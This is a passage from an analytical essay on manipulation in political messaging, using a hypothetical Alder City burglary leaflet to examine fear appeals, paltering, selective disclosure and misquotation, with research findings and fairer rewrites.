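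A calm message can fail the same test. If the lead level were 50 times the legal limit, the councillor's reply about "minor variations in water quality" would encourage much less worry than the facts justify.

One objection to the test is that political opponents disagree about what deserves anger or fear. One voter is angry about a tax cut for the rich, and another about a tax rise. Anyone who applies the test will be tempted to judge their own side's anger fitting and the other side's excessive. Such disagreement was one reason Noggle's 1996 account relied on the influencer's own ideals.

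But much of the test concerns facts, such as whether there is lead in the water and whether the council controls the supply. The third condition is harder because it mixes facts with values. Two Alder City residents may both know that the yearly risk of burglary is about 1 in 150 and still feel differently about it, perhaps because one lives alone and the other has little worth stealing. Neither is mistaken, so the test should allow either reaction. A message should fail the test only if the emotion depends on getting the facts wrong.

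One way to check is to imagine adding the missing fact. A reader of draft C might vaguely assume that burglars hit one home in five each year. If learning the real figure would give that reader good reason to calm down, the leaflet's appeal depended on the error. This is true even if the reader would still feel afraid, since some fears persist long after people know better.

On this reading, the test can't settle disputes in which the two sides agree on the facts but differ over values, as they often do over abortion. In those disputes, it will pass almost any degree of anger. That seems right, because deciding whose values deserved anger would mean taking sides in the election. The test will therefore reject fewer messages than many people would like, but it still rejects a leaflet that invents an immigrant crime wave, however closely the leaflet matches its readers' existing hostility.

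### What makes a fear appeal work

A fear appeal describes a threat to move people to take an action that supposedly averts it. Psychologists distinguish three things such a message can stress. Severity is how bad the harm would be, susceptibility is how likely it is to happen to the reader, and efficacy is whether the recommended action works and whether the reader can take it.

A message's emotional appeal can change while its statistics stay the same. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) gives an example from a study of breast cancer messages. One version said that one woman in fourteen would develop the disease. Another gave the same figure and added, "You also run that risk!" The added sentence makes the risk personal without giving any new information about the odds.

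Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of 127 articles, covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. In each study, one group saw a frightening message, and a comparison group saw a less frightening one or none at all. The researchers measured how far people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour moved in the direction the message recommended. The average effect was modest, at 0.29 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.35. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had seen the frightening message would be closer to its position about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if fear made no difference.

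Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear messages with an efficacy statement had an average effect of 0.43, about twice the 0.21 for those without one. Messages that stressed both severity and susceptibility averaged 0.39, and those that stressed neither averaged 0.12, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. Fear also worked better for actions people take once (0.43) than for habits they have to keep up (0.21). That might favour election campaigns, since they ask for a single vote. The researchers found no condition in which fear backfired, although practitioners have repeatedly warned that it does.

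They also compared very frightening messages with moderately frightening ones and found almost no difference (-0.05). The comparison used only 21 samples, and the interval ran from -0.34 to 0.24, so a moderate difference in either direction is possible. Even so, a campaign worker who keeps asking a drafting tool for a scarier version may be gaining nothing.

Most of the samples, around 200, tested health messages, and just 13 dealt with the environment or society. The average effect in those 13 was 0.24, with an interval that nearly included zero. Only 71 samples measured whether people felt afraid, so some of the messages may have worked through disgust or anger instead.

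Health and political fear appeals also differ in how well evidence supports the remedy. A leaflet about measles can cite good evidence that the vaccine prevents the disease, but a campaign leaflet about burglary recommends voting for the challenger, and the two candidates disagree about whether that would prevent any burglaries. Claiming that a remedy works makes a fear appeal stronger if people believe the claim, even when it is false. A political fear appeal can therefore describe a real danger and still mislead people about how to prevent it.

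### Fear in campaign advertisements

Brader tested political fear during a real campaign, the 1998 Democratic primary for governor of Massachusetts, in which Scott Harshbarger and Patricia McGovern were competing. That summer, he recruited 286 adults in the state, who thought they were in a study of what people learn from television news. They watched half of a local news programme with one campaign ad inserted in the break, and answered questions before and after.

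In the fear experiment, 118 of these people heard a negative script. It included the line "It's happening right now in your neighborhood", according to *Stoking the Voters' Passions*, a blog post about Brader's research (Bownds, 2006). One group heard the script over plain pictures of local communities and government buildings, with no music. The other group heard it with tense, discordant music and grainy black-and-white pictures of violence and drug use.

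The music and pictures added 26 percentage points to the share of people the ad won over. More than one in four viewers of the frightening version switched to the ad's candidate after being undecided or leaning towards the opponent. There was no clear effect on interest in the campaign or intention to vote.

Some of the results suggest that the fear engaged viewers' reason rather than bypassing it. Viewers of the frightening version were 21 percentage points more likely to remember a related news story that came after the ad. They also seemed to rely less on habit. In Brader's statistical model of how people chose, their earlier preference accounted for 21% of the combined influences among those who saw the plain ad and 2% among those who saw the frightening one. Their views of the candidates on the issues accounted for 16% and 35%, respectively, and their views of the candidates' personal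 qualities for 30% and 40%. Brader concludes that emotional appeals can encourage the kind of reasoned choice that supporters of democracy want.

That conclusion is too generous to the ads, because fear can make people attentive and easier to lead at the same time. Brader made versions for both candidates by swapping the names, so the same frightening pictures could promote either Harshbarger or McGovern. The pictures contained no information about which of them would reduce crime. Viewers may well have thought harder about the issues, but the ad had just given them a one-sided account of them.

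Cheerful ads did no more to encourage reflection than frightening ones. In a parallel experiment, Brader added uplifting music and colourful pictures of children to a positive script. People's stated intention to vote rose by 29 percentage points, and they stuck more firmly to the candidate they already preferred. The share who remembered the related news story fell from 22% to 9%, though the drop was only marginally significant. The cheerful pictures seem to have made viewers less curious about the issues than frightening pictures did, yet hardly anyone complains that pictures of smiling children are manipulative.

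These were small groups, and Brader warns that a laboratory experiment can show that an effect exists but not how large it is in a real campaign. The setting also made persuasion easy. Only 30% of participants could name their choice beforehand, and both candidates came from the same party, so party loyalty couldn't decide their choice. In contests between parties, emotional ads may mostly reach people who already agree. Grüning and Schubert (2022), in *Emotional Campaigning in Politics*, found that anger and the feeling of being moved motivate people to support a candidate and party. But according to the news summary *Emotionally manipulative political ads fail at swaying new voters*, Democrats and Republicans both respond more emotionally to their own party's ads, which suggests most ads do little to win over anyone else.

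Brader needed digital editing and a professional narrator to make his two versions. A campaign can now make the same thing with an AI tool in minutes, and try 20 soundtracks instead of one. Brader also cites earlier experiments, going back to 1936, in which emotional words or images made political leaflets more persuasive.

### Different ways to word the same risk

The word "framing" covers two quite different ways of making a fact seem more or less frightening.

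Equivalent wording gives the same information in different forms, as when a surgeon describes an operation as having a 90% survival rate or a 10% fatality rate. Each figure follows from the other, so a patient who notices can undo the effect of the wording by subtracting from 100%, and a surgeon who wants to be fair can give both.

Selective emphasis presents some facts and leaves out others. If a surgeon mentions the survival rate but not that a quarter of survivors lose the use of a hand, the patient can't calculate that risk from the survival rate. This omission can be much worse than a choice of wording. It is also avoidable, because the surgeon has to use some wording but doesn't have to leave out the risk.

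Loaded names fall somewhere between the two. Noggle describes how the consultant Frank Luntz advised Republicans to replace "estate tax" with "death tax". Both phrases refer to the same tax, but "death tax" might suggest to some people that everyone who dies will owe it, and they can't correct that impression by examining the phrase more closely.

Relative and absolute risk figures aren't equivalent, though they can look like two wordings of the same fact. A relative figure compares one risk with another, while an absolute figure gives the risk itself. Between 2021 and 2025, an Alder City household's yearly risk of burglary went from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 150. That is a relative rise of 32%, the figure in draft B, and an absolute rise of 1.6 burglaries a year for every 1,000 households. Readers can work out the 32% from the two yearly risks, but they can't work out either risk from the 32%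 alone.

The table compares some true statements a drafting tool could make from the same records, along with draft C's question. It assumes no home had two burglaries in a year.

| Wording | What it tells a reader about the risk to one home |
|---|---|
| "Burglars broke into about 1 home in 150 last year" | The yearly risk |
| "149 homes in 150 had no burglary last year" | The same risk, with the emphasis on safety |
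| "330 burglaries among 50,000 households last year" | The same risk, for anyone willing to do the division |
| "At this rate, about 1 home in 16 will have a burglary within ten years" | A larger number for the same risk, because the period is longer |
| "Burglaries up 32% since 2021" | The change but not the level, which could be 1 in 15 or 1 in 15,000 |
| "Nearly one burglary every day" | Almost nothing without the size of the city |
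| "Will your home be next?" | Nothing |

The first four wordings are fair, although the ten-year version needs to show its time period in letters as large as the number. "Nearly one burglary every day" may be the most misleading of the true statements, because it sounds concrete. It would be true of a village where burglars broke into every home each year and of a huge city where burglary was almost unknown.

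### The Daisy and Willie Horton advertisements

Lyndon Johnson's 1964 Daisy advertisement, which showed a small child with a flower and then a nuclear explosion, does surprisingly well on most of the test. Nuclear war was a real danger, two years after the Cuban missile crisis. It would have been about as bad as anything people could imagine, so strong fear was hardly excessive. Few fears are more relevant to choosing a president, who commands the nuclear weapons.

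The advertisement never names Barry Goldwater, and the evidence for what it hints about him is weak. Viewers in 1964 had some grounds for thinking him the riskier choice. He had voted against the 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests, and he had talked about giving military commanders more control over smaller nuclear weapons. That record was a reason to worry about his judgement, but it came nowhere near showing that a vote for him would probably kill the child on the screen. The fear of nuclear war was fitting, but the advertisement tied it to Goldwater much more firmly than the facts allowed. A version that quoted his record and let viewers judge it would have been fair, and it would still have been frightening.

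The Willie Horton advertisement of 1988 has a different fault. It attacked Michael Dukakis, the Massachusetts governor running for president against George Bush. As Noggle describes it, the ad concerned an African American man with a murder conviction who committed more violent crimes while on furlough, or temporary release, under a state programme. The crimes really happened, and Dukakis had some responsibility for the policy. A Republican governor had started the furloughs, but Dukakis vetoed a 1976 bill that would have excluded prisoners convicted of first-degree murder.

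But a viewer can't judge from one case how dangerous the programme was. Horton would have been a fair example of a disastrous policy if one furlough in ten had led to a violent crime, but a terrible exception if the figure was one in many thousands. The ad gave no rate, so viewers had only Horton's case to judge by. It also showed his photograph. For viewers who already associated black men with crime, his face could add fear that no fact about furloughs supported.

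The ad was also less relevant to the election than the Daisy ad. Presidents don't run state prisons, and Massachusetts had stopped furloughs for first-degree murderers by the time people voted. But a governor's record is evidence of how he would govern as president, so the subject was legitimate. An ad that criticised the veto, gave the rate of violent crime on furlough and left out the photograph would have made the case without the distortion.

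### Drafts C and A

Draft C meets the first condition of the test, because burglars did break into 330 Alder City homes, but its wording is a problem. "Your" makes the danger personal, as the extra sentence in the breast cancer study did, but that sentence followed a figure and Draft C gives none. "Next" suggests that burglars are working their way down a list. And because the line is a question, the challenger can deny having claimed anything.

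If last year's rate continues, a typical home has about a 1 in 150 chance of being broken into in the coming year, so the answer to the headline's question is almost certainly no. A leaflet that printed this answer under the headline would look ridiculous, which strongly suggests that the headline depends on readers not knowing the answer.

Draft C's tone is far too alarming for a burglary risk of 1 in 150. The draft has some defense, since voters know that election leaflets exaggerate, they know more about their own street than the challenger does, and some streets may have a risk well above the average. A resident with an accurate idea of the danger would probably throw the leaflet away, but one who has no idea how common burglary is can judge only by the leaflet's tone.

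The draft also gives no reason to think that voting for the challenger would prevent any burglaries. It therefore fails on both strength and relevance, which makes it manipulation, though of a fairly mild kind. An easy fix is to write "Burglars broke into about 1 Alder City home in 150 last year. Here is how I would bring that down" and follow it with a real plan. This version keeps the subject and some of the worry.

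Whether the fear fits the danger also depends on who receives the leaflet. If the campaign sends draft C only to a street that had six burglaries last month, the fear is closer to fitting. If it uses software to find people who live alone and worry about crime, the same words will produce more fear, though the danger to these readers may be no greater. The strength of their fear then comes from the campaign's choice of readers, not from the police figures.

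Draft A prints the figures for all three years, but readers would still need the number of households to work out their own risk. Adding "about 1 home in 150" would give them that risk directly. The victim's story conveys what a burglary is like for the person who comes home to it, which the figures can't do.

The story could still mislead. Suppose the victim woke to find a man with a knife in the bedroom, while nearly all of the other 329 burglaries happened when nobody was home. Every word of the leaflet would be true, and the figures would correctly show how often burglaries happen. But they wouldn't show how rarely burglaries turn out like that one, so readers would overestimate how severe a typical burglary is. The challenger could fix this by using the story of a more typical burglary, or by adding a sentence such as "In most of last year's burglaries, nobody was home."

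A drafting tool can't be expected to know which burglaries are typical if the brief contains only one victim's account and three totals. It can ask the user, or leave a gap in the draft for the missing fact. Draft A passes the test if its story is typical, or if the leaflet says that it isn't. The draft may frighten some readers a little, but they have some reason for fear in a city with 330 burglaries a year.

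## True statements selected to mislead

The only number in draft B of the Alder City leaflet, a 32% rise in burglaries since 2021, is correct. But burglaries also fell by 17.5% between 2019 and 2025, from 400 to 330. If the challenger printed the first percentage and Mayor Lind printed the second, people who read only one of the leaflets would form opposite impressions of the city, even though neither leaflet contained a false statement.

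### Lies, hints and palters

A liar states something they believe to be false so that others will believe it. If the challenger had read the police figures and still wrote "Burglary is higher than ever", that would be a lie, because burglary was higher in 2019.

Draft B makes no such claim, but it may lead readers to the same belief. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners in ordinary conversation assume a speaker is trying to be helpful by saying enough and staying relevant, and they use that assumption to work out what the speaker means. In one of his examples, a professor writes a reference for a philosophy job that mentions only the candidate's excellent English and regular attendance. The employer concludes that the candidate is bad at philosophy, because a professor who could praise the candidate's philosophy would have done so. A reader of draft B similarly assumes that the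 writer had a good reason to start from 2021 and would have said so if burglary had been much worse two years earlier. This gives the reader a misleading impression, a false belief that a message invites without stating it.

Deliberately misleading people this way is called paltering, which *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines as actively using truthful statements to create a false impression. In the paper's example, a company's sales have grown for ten years but will probably be flat next year. Asked about next year, a palterer replies that sales have grown consistently for ten years. Someone who only fails to correct a customer's mistaken optimism is misleading by omission, which is passive. Draft B is a palter if the challenger knows the 2019 figure and expects readers to get the wrong idea. If the challenger has never seen that figure, the leaflet is not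 a palter, though it misleads people just as much.

Selective evidence is true evidence cherry-picked to favour one side, with contrary evidence left out. It doesn't always mislead. When a candidate lists three achievements on a leaflet, readers know the candidate chose them because they are favourable. Ordinary advocacy consists largely of this kind of selection, so a rule against selective evidence would prohibit most campaigning.

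The philosopher Jennifer Saul argues in *Just go ahead and lie* that, all else being equal, misleading someone with a true statement is no better than lying, though many people feel that it is. Outside a few special contexts, she argues, a person who feels the need to deceive might as well lie. Her grounds, as Webber (2023) summarises them, are that the two need not differ in intention or outcome, or even much in the means used. In an example from *Lying, Misleading, and What is Said* (Saul, 2012), someone wants a guest with a fatal peanut allergy to eat a meal containing peanut oil. It hardly seems to matter whether they use a lie or a carefully worded truth.

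*Lying, Misleading, and Dishonesty* sets Saul's argument beside Seana Shiffrin's case that lying is distinctively wrong. One reason to side with Shiffrin is that people need some statements they can take at face value. Voters who catch a campaign paltering can still trust its literal words and be warier of its hints, which they can't do once they catch it lying. That gives campaigns a decent reason to keep their sentences true, but it doesn't help the reader of draft B, who ends up with the false belief either way.

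### Experiments on paltering

Rogers and colleagues ran two pilot studies and six experiments, all about negotiations. In one, 550 people recruited online imagined selling a used car that had twice failed to start in the past year but had started without trouble in severe cold the week before. A buyer asks whether it has ever had problems. About half the sellers could either admit the problems or lie. The others could either admit them or palter by describing the smooth drive and the cold start. A sale would earn participants a dollar, and the researchers told them the chance of one was 30% with the truth, 80% with the lie and 60% with the palter. Of those who could palter, 71% did, while 55% of those who could lie did, even though lying was more likely to earn them the dollar.

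In a second, face-to-face experiment, 80 students each played the seller of a piece of land worth far more for commercial development than for housing. The buyer, played by someone secretly working for the researchers, planned to develop it commercially. When the seller asked about this, the buyer told the truth, lied, or paltered with a statement such as "We have only ever developed residential property before."

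| Buyer's answer | Sellers who thought the plan was commercial | Average lowest price sellers would accept | Buyer's honesty, rated after the truth came out (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.64 million | 5.99 |
| Palter | 8% | $46.46 million | 2.98 |
| Lie | 3% | $45.23 million | 2.32 |

The palter worked about as well as the lie, and sellers resented it about as much. None of the differences between the bottom two rows is statistically significant, though a study of 80 people could easily miss a small one.

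People who palter judge it less harshly than the people they mislead. In an online version with 98 pairs, buyers told to palter rated their own honesty at 5.0 out of 7, while the sellers they misled rated it at 2.8. More pairs also failed to reach a deal in the paltering group, seven of 47 against one of 51 in the honest group. Palterers who closed a deal made $1.6 million more in the game, but once the failed deals were included, the two groups earned almost the same. A fifth of the buyers told to answer accurately paltered anyway.

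The researchers also surveyed 184 executives on a negotiation course. Fifty-two per cent said they paltered in some or most of their negotiations, compared with 21% who said they lied. About a third thought of their palters as honest. The survey needs more caution than the experiments. A Harvard investigation found that one of the co-authors, Francesca Gino, had committed research misconduct in other papers, which she denies. On Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, where the co-authors account for their data, three of the other four say that Gino helped collect the data for the executive survey but not for the other studies, and the fourth didn't know. Rogers has posted the survey data online.

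In one experiment, 130 people chose the reply they would send if they wouldn't say anything untrue but wanted the most money for the car, and 78% picked the palter. A campaign gives a drafting tool nearly the same brief when it asks for the hardest-hitting leaflet that contains no false statements. In another experiment, people judged their own palter less harshly when it didn't answer a direct question (3.41 out of 7 for ethics) than when it did (2.74). A leaflet almost never answers a direct question, so its writer may feel few qualms about paltering.

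Voters are in a worse position than the sellers in these experiments. The sellers found out they had been misled because the researchers handed them an envelope containing the truth. Damage to reputation can discourage a palterer only if someone also shows voters the truth.

### How much three bad facts should count

How much a reader should change their mind after seeing true but selected evidence depends on how the campaign selected it. A small calculation shows how much the selection matters.

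Suppose Lind introduced a new policing policy, and the city publishes ten indicators of its results, such as burglaries, response times and the share of cases solved. If the policy failed, each indicator has a 0.7 probability of looking bad. If it worked, the probability is 0.3, because some numbers get worse even when things are improving. The indicators are independent. A reader who initially thinks failure and success are equally likely gets a leaflet reporting three bad indicators.

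A trusting reader takes the three for a random sample:

- If the policy failed, three indicators picked at random would all look bad with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343.
- If it worked, the probability would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027.
- Since the reader began at even odds, the probability of failure is now 0.343 / (0.343 + 0.027) = 0.927, or about 93%.

A wary reader knows that the campaign looks through all ten indicators and reports three bad ones whenever it can find them. To this reader, the leaflet reveals only that at least three of the ten looked bad:

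- If the policy failed, the probabilities of finding no bad indicators, one or two are 0.000006, 0.000138 and 0.001447. They add up to 0.0016, so the campaign finds at least three with probability 0.9984.
- If the policy worked, the same three probabilities are 0.0282, 0.1211 and 0.2335. They add up to 0.3828, so the campaign still finds at least three with probability 0.6172.
- The probability of failure is 0.9984 / (0.9984 + 0.6172) = 0.618, or about 62%.

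The campaign could have printed this leaflet about most successful policies, which is why the wary reader learns so little from it.

If the reader knows that the campaign prints every bad indicator it can find, they can infer from the three on the leaflet that the other seven looked good. That combination is about 30 times as likely if the policy worked as if it failed, so the probability of failure drops to about 3%.

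The same leaflet therefore justifies 93%, 62% or 3%, depending on what the reader knows about how the campaign chose its facts. The trusting reader's arithmetic is correct, and 93% would be right if somebody had chosen the three indicators at random. (It would be too high for most real indicators, which tend to rise and fall together.) The leaflet misleads by getting the reader to treat the campaign's selection as random.

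### Why sceptical readers can force disclosure

If readers know that a sender is choosing the facts, they can assume that whatever the sender leaves out is unfavorable. In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), Milgrom showed that under certain conditions this forces the sender to reveal everything relevant. In his model, a salesman has several pieces of data about a product and can withhold any of them but can't misreport them.

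Suppose, for example, an auditor gives every mayor a score from 1 to 5, and each mayor can publish the score or keep quiet about it. If voters assumed that a silent mayor was average, a mayor with a 5 would publish. Voters would then know that a silent mayor had at most a 4, so mayors with a 4 would publish too, to distinguish themselves from mayors with lower scores. Mayors with a 3 and then a 2 would do the same, until voters could infer that any silent mayor had a 1. Voters would end up knowing every score without a law requiring disclosure.

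A reader this sceptical would ask why draft B starts in 2021 and assume that earlier years would weaken the challenger's case. The challenger would then gain nothing by leaving out 2019.

Milgrom says the result requires that the buyer can, in effect, verify a statement like "I have reported everything I know". Voters can't do that. They know an auditor's score exists, but not which figures were in the challenger's brief or whether the police counted burglaries the same way in 2019. They therefore can't tell an honest campaign that never had the earlier figure from one that hid it.

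Limited space is another problem, even for perfectly sceptical readers. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only some of the facts. In one equilibrium of that version, the salesman always reports the most favourable facts that fit, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. A leaflet with room for three indicators presents the same situation, and the wary reader's 62% is about the best anyone can do with it.

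The buyer in the model also has a strong reason to think hard, because a bad purchase costs money. A single vote almost never decides an election, so few people will take the time to work out what a leaflet has left out.

Laboratory experiments suggest that many people aren't sceptical enough when information is withheld. In a simple game in Jin, Luca and Martin's (2021) *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, senders could reveal or withhold information. They revealed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers weren't suspicious enough of the silence unless they got repeated feedback. Elections provide very little such feedback. People seem no better at interpreting partial disclosure. In an experiment in *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, senders could disclose two attributes. The senders expected receivers to become more suspicious if they disclosed only one, but receivers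 didn't.

In these games, a sender conceals information by keeping quiet about it. Draft B is slightly different because it gives the reader a figure, but one that was selected from others. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment designed to separate the two, in which a sender discloses verifiable evidence chosen from a larger pool. The theory's main predictions held up, and the results suggest that the problem is selection more than concealment.

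### Propaganda made of real studies

The tobacco industry used selected true statements to mislead people for decades. In 1954, a research committee set up by American cigarette companies sent a pamphlet to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers. The pamphlet stressed the studies that suited the industry and questioned the rest. Historians have documented the campaign in detail, but it's hard to know how much difference it made, because smoking was popular and the companies also gave money to politicians.

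*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) uses a computer model to isolate the effect. A group of simulated scientists compares two treatments. The old one works half the time and the new one slightly more often, say 55%, but nobody knows at first that the new one is better. In each round, scientists who favour the new treatment test it, share their results with colleagues and update their beliefs by the rules of probability. Policy makers, who do no research, start out doubtful about the new treatment and learn from some of the scientists. They also hear from a propagandist, who searches all the results and passes on only those that make the new treatment look worse.

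Nobody in the model fakes anything, and the scientists publish every result. But in many of the simulations with the propagandist, the scientists became almost certain of the truth while the policy makers became almost certain of the opposite. Without the propagandist, the policy makers' beliefs followed the scientists' with a short delay.

The propagandist depends on real studies that come out wrong by chance, which happens often when studies are small. If a treatment works 55% of the time, it will work in fewer than half of cases in about 26% of ten-patient studies. With 1,000 patients per study, this will happen in fewer than one in 1,000 studies. In the model, policy makers were much harder to fool when studies were large, when the new treatment was clearly better, or when they listened to more of the scientists.

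Adding scientists often made matters worse. If each policy maker could listen to only a fixed number of scientists, the extra research mostly gave the propagandist more stray results to choose from. A propagandist who paid for new research did best by splitting it into the smallest possible studies and publishing the ones that supported the propagandist's position.

The model favours the propagandist a good deal because its policy makers treat the propagandist's results like anyone else's, as the trusting reader did with the 93%. They can also count a study twice, once from the scientist and once from the propagandist. Weatherall and colleagues removed the double counting and got similar but weaker effects. They didn't test policy makers who suspect that someone is picking the results, so the model shows only how selection affects people who don't suspect it. It doesn't show how many real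 people are that trusting.

### The advocate's defence

Campaign workers answer that everyone knows the challenger's leaflet gives the challenger's side, so readers discount it. They add that Lind will reply with the other side, and voters can compare the two. Nobody expects a defence lawyer to help the prosecution, they argue, or calls the lawyer a manipulator for not doing so.

The defence is right about much campaigning. In the calculation, a reader's estimate falls from 93% to 62% once they know that the campaign picks its facts, which is a large correction. Rival campaigns also have a motive to find facts that the other side would prefer to hide. But in a courtroom, the jury knows whom each lawyer represents and hears both of them on the same evidence. Campaigns often lack one or more of these safeguards.

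Suppose the challenger's campaign writes and pays for the leaflet but issues it under the name "Alder City Safety Forum" and makes it look like a council newsletter. Readers have no particular reason to think that anyone picked the indicators, and they may well go to 93%. The campaign can't claim that everyone knew the leaflet was partisan, because it hid its name.

The defence also weakens when different voters get different messages, because Lind can't rebut a claim without knowing about it. But Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani (2019), in *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure*, model campaigns that use personal data to choose which facts to tell each voter, and show that both campaigns and voters can benefit. A cyclist might rather hear about bike lanes than parking. The results depend on how much campaigns compete and whether voters are wary of them, and the advocate's defence assumes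 both competition and wariness.

Sometimes no reply arrives, because the leaflet lands the day before the vote or the opponent has no money left. A reply may also go to people who never saw the leaflet.

Even a prompt reply can leave readers without an accurate picture. Suppose three of the ten indicators looked bad and seven looked good, and the full record would put the chance of failure at 3%. The challenger prints the three bad ones, and Lind answers with three good ones. A trusting reader who sees both leaflets returns to a 50% estimate of failure. So does a wary reader who knows that each side picks its best three, because a record with at least three good and three bad indicators is equally likely whether the policy failed or worked. Lind's reply cancels the effect of the challenger's leaflet, but neither reader learns that the policy probably worked.

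Weatherall and colleagues found a similar effect when they replaced the propagandist with a well-meaning journalist. The journalist reported one result for each side in every round, much as the US Fairness Doctrine, in force from 1949 to 1987, required broadcasters to balance their coverage of controversial topics. Policy makers who relied on this journalist were slower to accept the better treatment.

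Lind would do better to supply the missing context than to pick favourable facts in return. "Seven of the ten indicators improved" settles the argument about the policy, and "Burglary is still lower than in 2019" corrects draft B. Both replies work only if Lind sees the leaflet in time and reaches the same readers.

### When an omission is manipulative

Affecting the information that people receive is, according to Keith Dowding, whom Noggle quotes, the most discussed form of manipulation in the literature. But every message leaves out almost everything, so an omission has to do something more specific before it counts. A reasonable test is that leaving out a fact makes a message manipulative when

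- the message invites a particular conclusion that bears on the reader's choice;
- the missing fact would give the reader good reason to drop that conclusion or hold it much less firmly; and
- the sender can't reasonably expect the reader to know the fact already, or to allow for its absence.

The test applies to the message. Whether the sender deserves blame also depends on what they knew and how carefully they checked.

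Most advocacy passes the test. A leaflet for a new tram line that describes faster journeys and never mentions the cost leads readers to think that the tram would be useful. The cost doesn't undermine that, and readers already know that trams are expensive. But if this tram would double local taxes, the leaflet fails, because readers wouldn't guess that and it would change many of their minds about voting for the tram. The test doesn't require a campaign to make its opponent's case. A challenger who writes about burglary can leave out Lind's excellent record on schools, since it has no bearing on burglary.

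Noggle gives the example of a candidate who deliberately conceals a plan to support a policy that most voters oppose. Such a candidate may never say anything misleading about the plan. But publishing a programme invites voters to believe that it contains the candidate's major plans, so leaving out one that would give them good reason to reconsider is manipulative.

The hardest part of the test is deciding what conclusion a message invites, because readers may interpret it differently. A campaign worker can find out easily by showing the draft to ten people who don't know the figures and asking what they now believe. If seven say that burglary must be at a record level, the draft invites that conclusion, whatever its writer intended.

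Draft B probably fails all three parts and counts as manipulative, even though its number is correct. On its own, "Burglaries up 32% since 2021" suggests that burglary is unusually high. The 2019 figure gives a reader good reason to doubt that, but few residents will remember it.

The challenger's one good counter-argument is that, if Lind took office at the end of 2021, that year is the natural starting point for judging Lind's record, since someone else was mayor in 2019. The narrower conclusion that burglary has risen under Lind would then be true, and the 2019 figure wouldn't refute it. The 2019 figure would still matter because 2021 was a pandemic year, when more people were at home and burglars had fewer empty houses to choose from, so some of the rise might have happened under any mayor. The headline also doesn't mention when Lind took office, so it encourages readers to draw the broad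 conclusion as well as the narrow one.

If Lind was already mayor in 2019, the counter-argument fails. Choosing 2021 would then hide a fall over the whole period, and the only obvious reason to choose it is that its figure was the lowest of the three.

Lind's leaflet can fail in the same way. "Burglary down 17.5% since 2019" gives the impression of steady progress and leaves out a rise of 80 burglaries since 2021. Either campaign could print "Burglaries fell from 400 in 2019 to 250 in 2021, then rose to 330 last year" and argue about the cause. The challenger could keep a pointed headline, such as "80 more burglaries than in 2021", as long as the 2019 figure appears clearly beneath it.

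### When AI does the searching

A campaign worker might look through ten indicators in an afternoon, while an AI system with access to the city's published data can look through all of them. If the police publish figures for ten types of crime in 12 districts, and a comparison can start in any of ten years, there are 1,200 true statements about how much a type of crime has risen or fallen in a district. Even if nothing has really changed in the city and only one comparison in 100 shows an alarming rise by chance, the system could still find about a dozen alarming statements for the campaign to use.

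The earlier calculation shows how this selection affects the evidence. In every row of the table below, the leaflet reports three bad indicators, and only the number of indicators the campaign could search varies.

| Indicators the campaign searched | Chance of finding three bad ones if the policy worked | Chance that the policy failed, for a reader who knows about the search |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 93% |
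| 5 | 16% | 84% |
| 10 | 62% | 62% |
| 20 | 96% | 51% |

(The matching figures in the third row are a coincidence.) With 20 indicators, the campaign can find three true facts to use against almost any successful policy, so those facts provide almost no evidence. A trusting reader still ends up 93% confident every time. Readers can't see the extra searching in the leaflet, so even those who have learned to discount campaign claims may discount them too little.

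The user may not notice either. A campaign worker who asks for the strongest true statistic about burglary gets one figure and never sees the 1,199 comparisons that the tool left out. Before printing anything, a careful user would make one more request, for the published figure that most weakens the claim. Lind's campaign can use the same kind of tool to find the 2019 figure within seconds of seeing draft B, and a curious voter can ask a chatbot. AI therefore makes replies easier too, but only for people who have seen the leaflet and thought to check it.

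Honest campaigns also suffer, because wary readers can't tell a challenger whose three bad indicators are typical of a bad record from one whose software picked them out of a good record, so they discount both. The honest challenger can avoid this by reporting every result on a list that someone else drew up. "Seven of the ten measures that the city publishes every year look bad" would make a reader in the example 97% sure that the record is bad, which is more than three hand-picked failures could do even with the most trusting reader.

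## Misquotation and invented speech

Draft D of the Alder City leaflet prints "We could cut night patrols" beside Mayor Lind's name. Wary readers discount the challenger's statistics because the challenger picked them, but they have less reason to discount this line, since it seems to come from Lind. The U.S. Supreme Court explained why quotations have this force in *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc.* (1991), a libel case about altered quotations. It said that readers take quotation marks to mean they are getting the speaker's own words, not a writer's interpretation, and that people readily believe damaging things someone admits about themselves.

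### From exact quotation to satire

Lind's full answer about the city budget was "We could cut night patrols, but that would be a mistake." The table lists six ways to use that answer, starting with the one closest to what Lind said.

| What the campaign publishes | Example | False belief it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Exact quotation in context | The full sentence, with a note that Lind was answering a question about the budget | None |
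| Clipped quotation | "We could cut night patrols." | Lind is open to cutting patrols |
| Paraphrase inside quotation marks | "Cutting patrols would be wrong." | Lind used these words |
| Real words spoken by a deepfake | An AI-made Lind says the full sentence and shrugs | Lind shrugged, and a camera recorded it |
| Invented words | An AI-made Lind says, "Who needs night patrols?" | Lind said this and doesn't value the patrols |
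| Open satire | A cartoon Lind hands out house keys to burglars | Nothing about events, but possibly something about Lind's policies |

How closely a message follows the speaker's wording is a poor guide to how badly it misleads. Draft D reverses Lind's view using only Lind's words, whereas the paraphrase conveys that view accurately in different words.

### Clipped quotations and draft D

A clipped quotation is a person's real words cut so that their meaning changes. In a January 2026 debate, James Talarico, a Democrat running for the Senate in Texas, compared the southern border to a front porch that should have "a giant welcome mat out front, and a lock on the door". An ad by Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate, showed him mentioning the welcome mat but left out the lock. The fact-checking organisation PolitiFact (2026) rated the ad's claim Mostly False.

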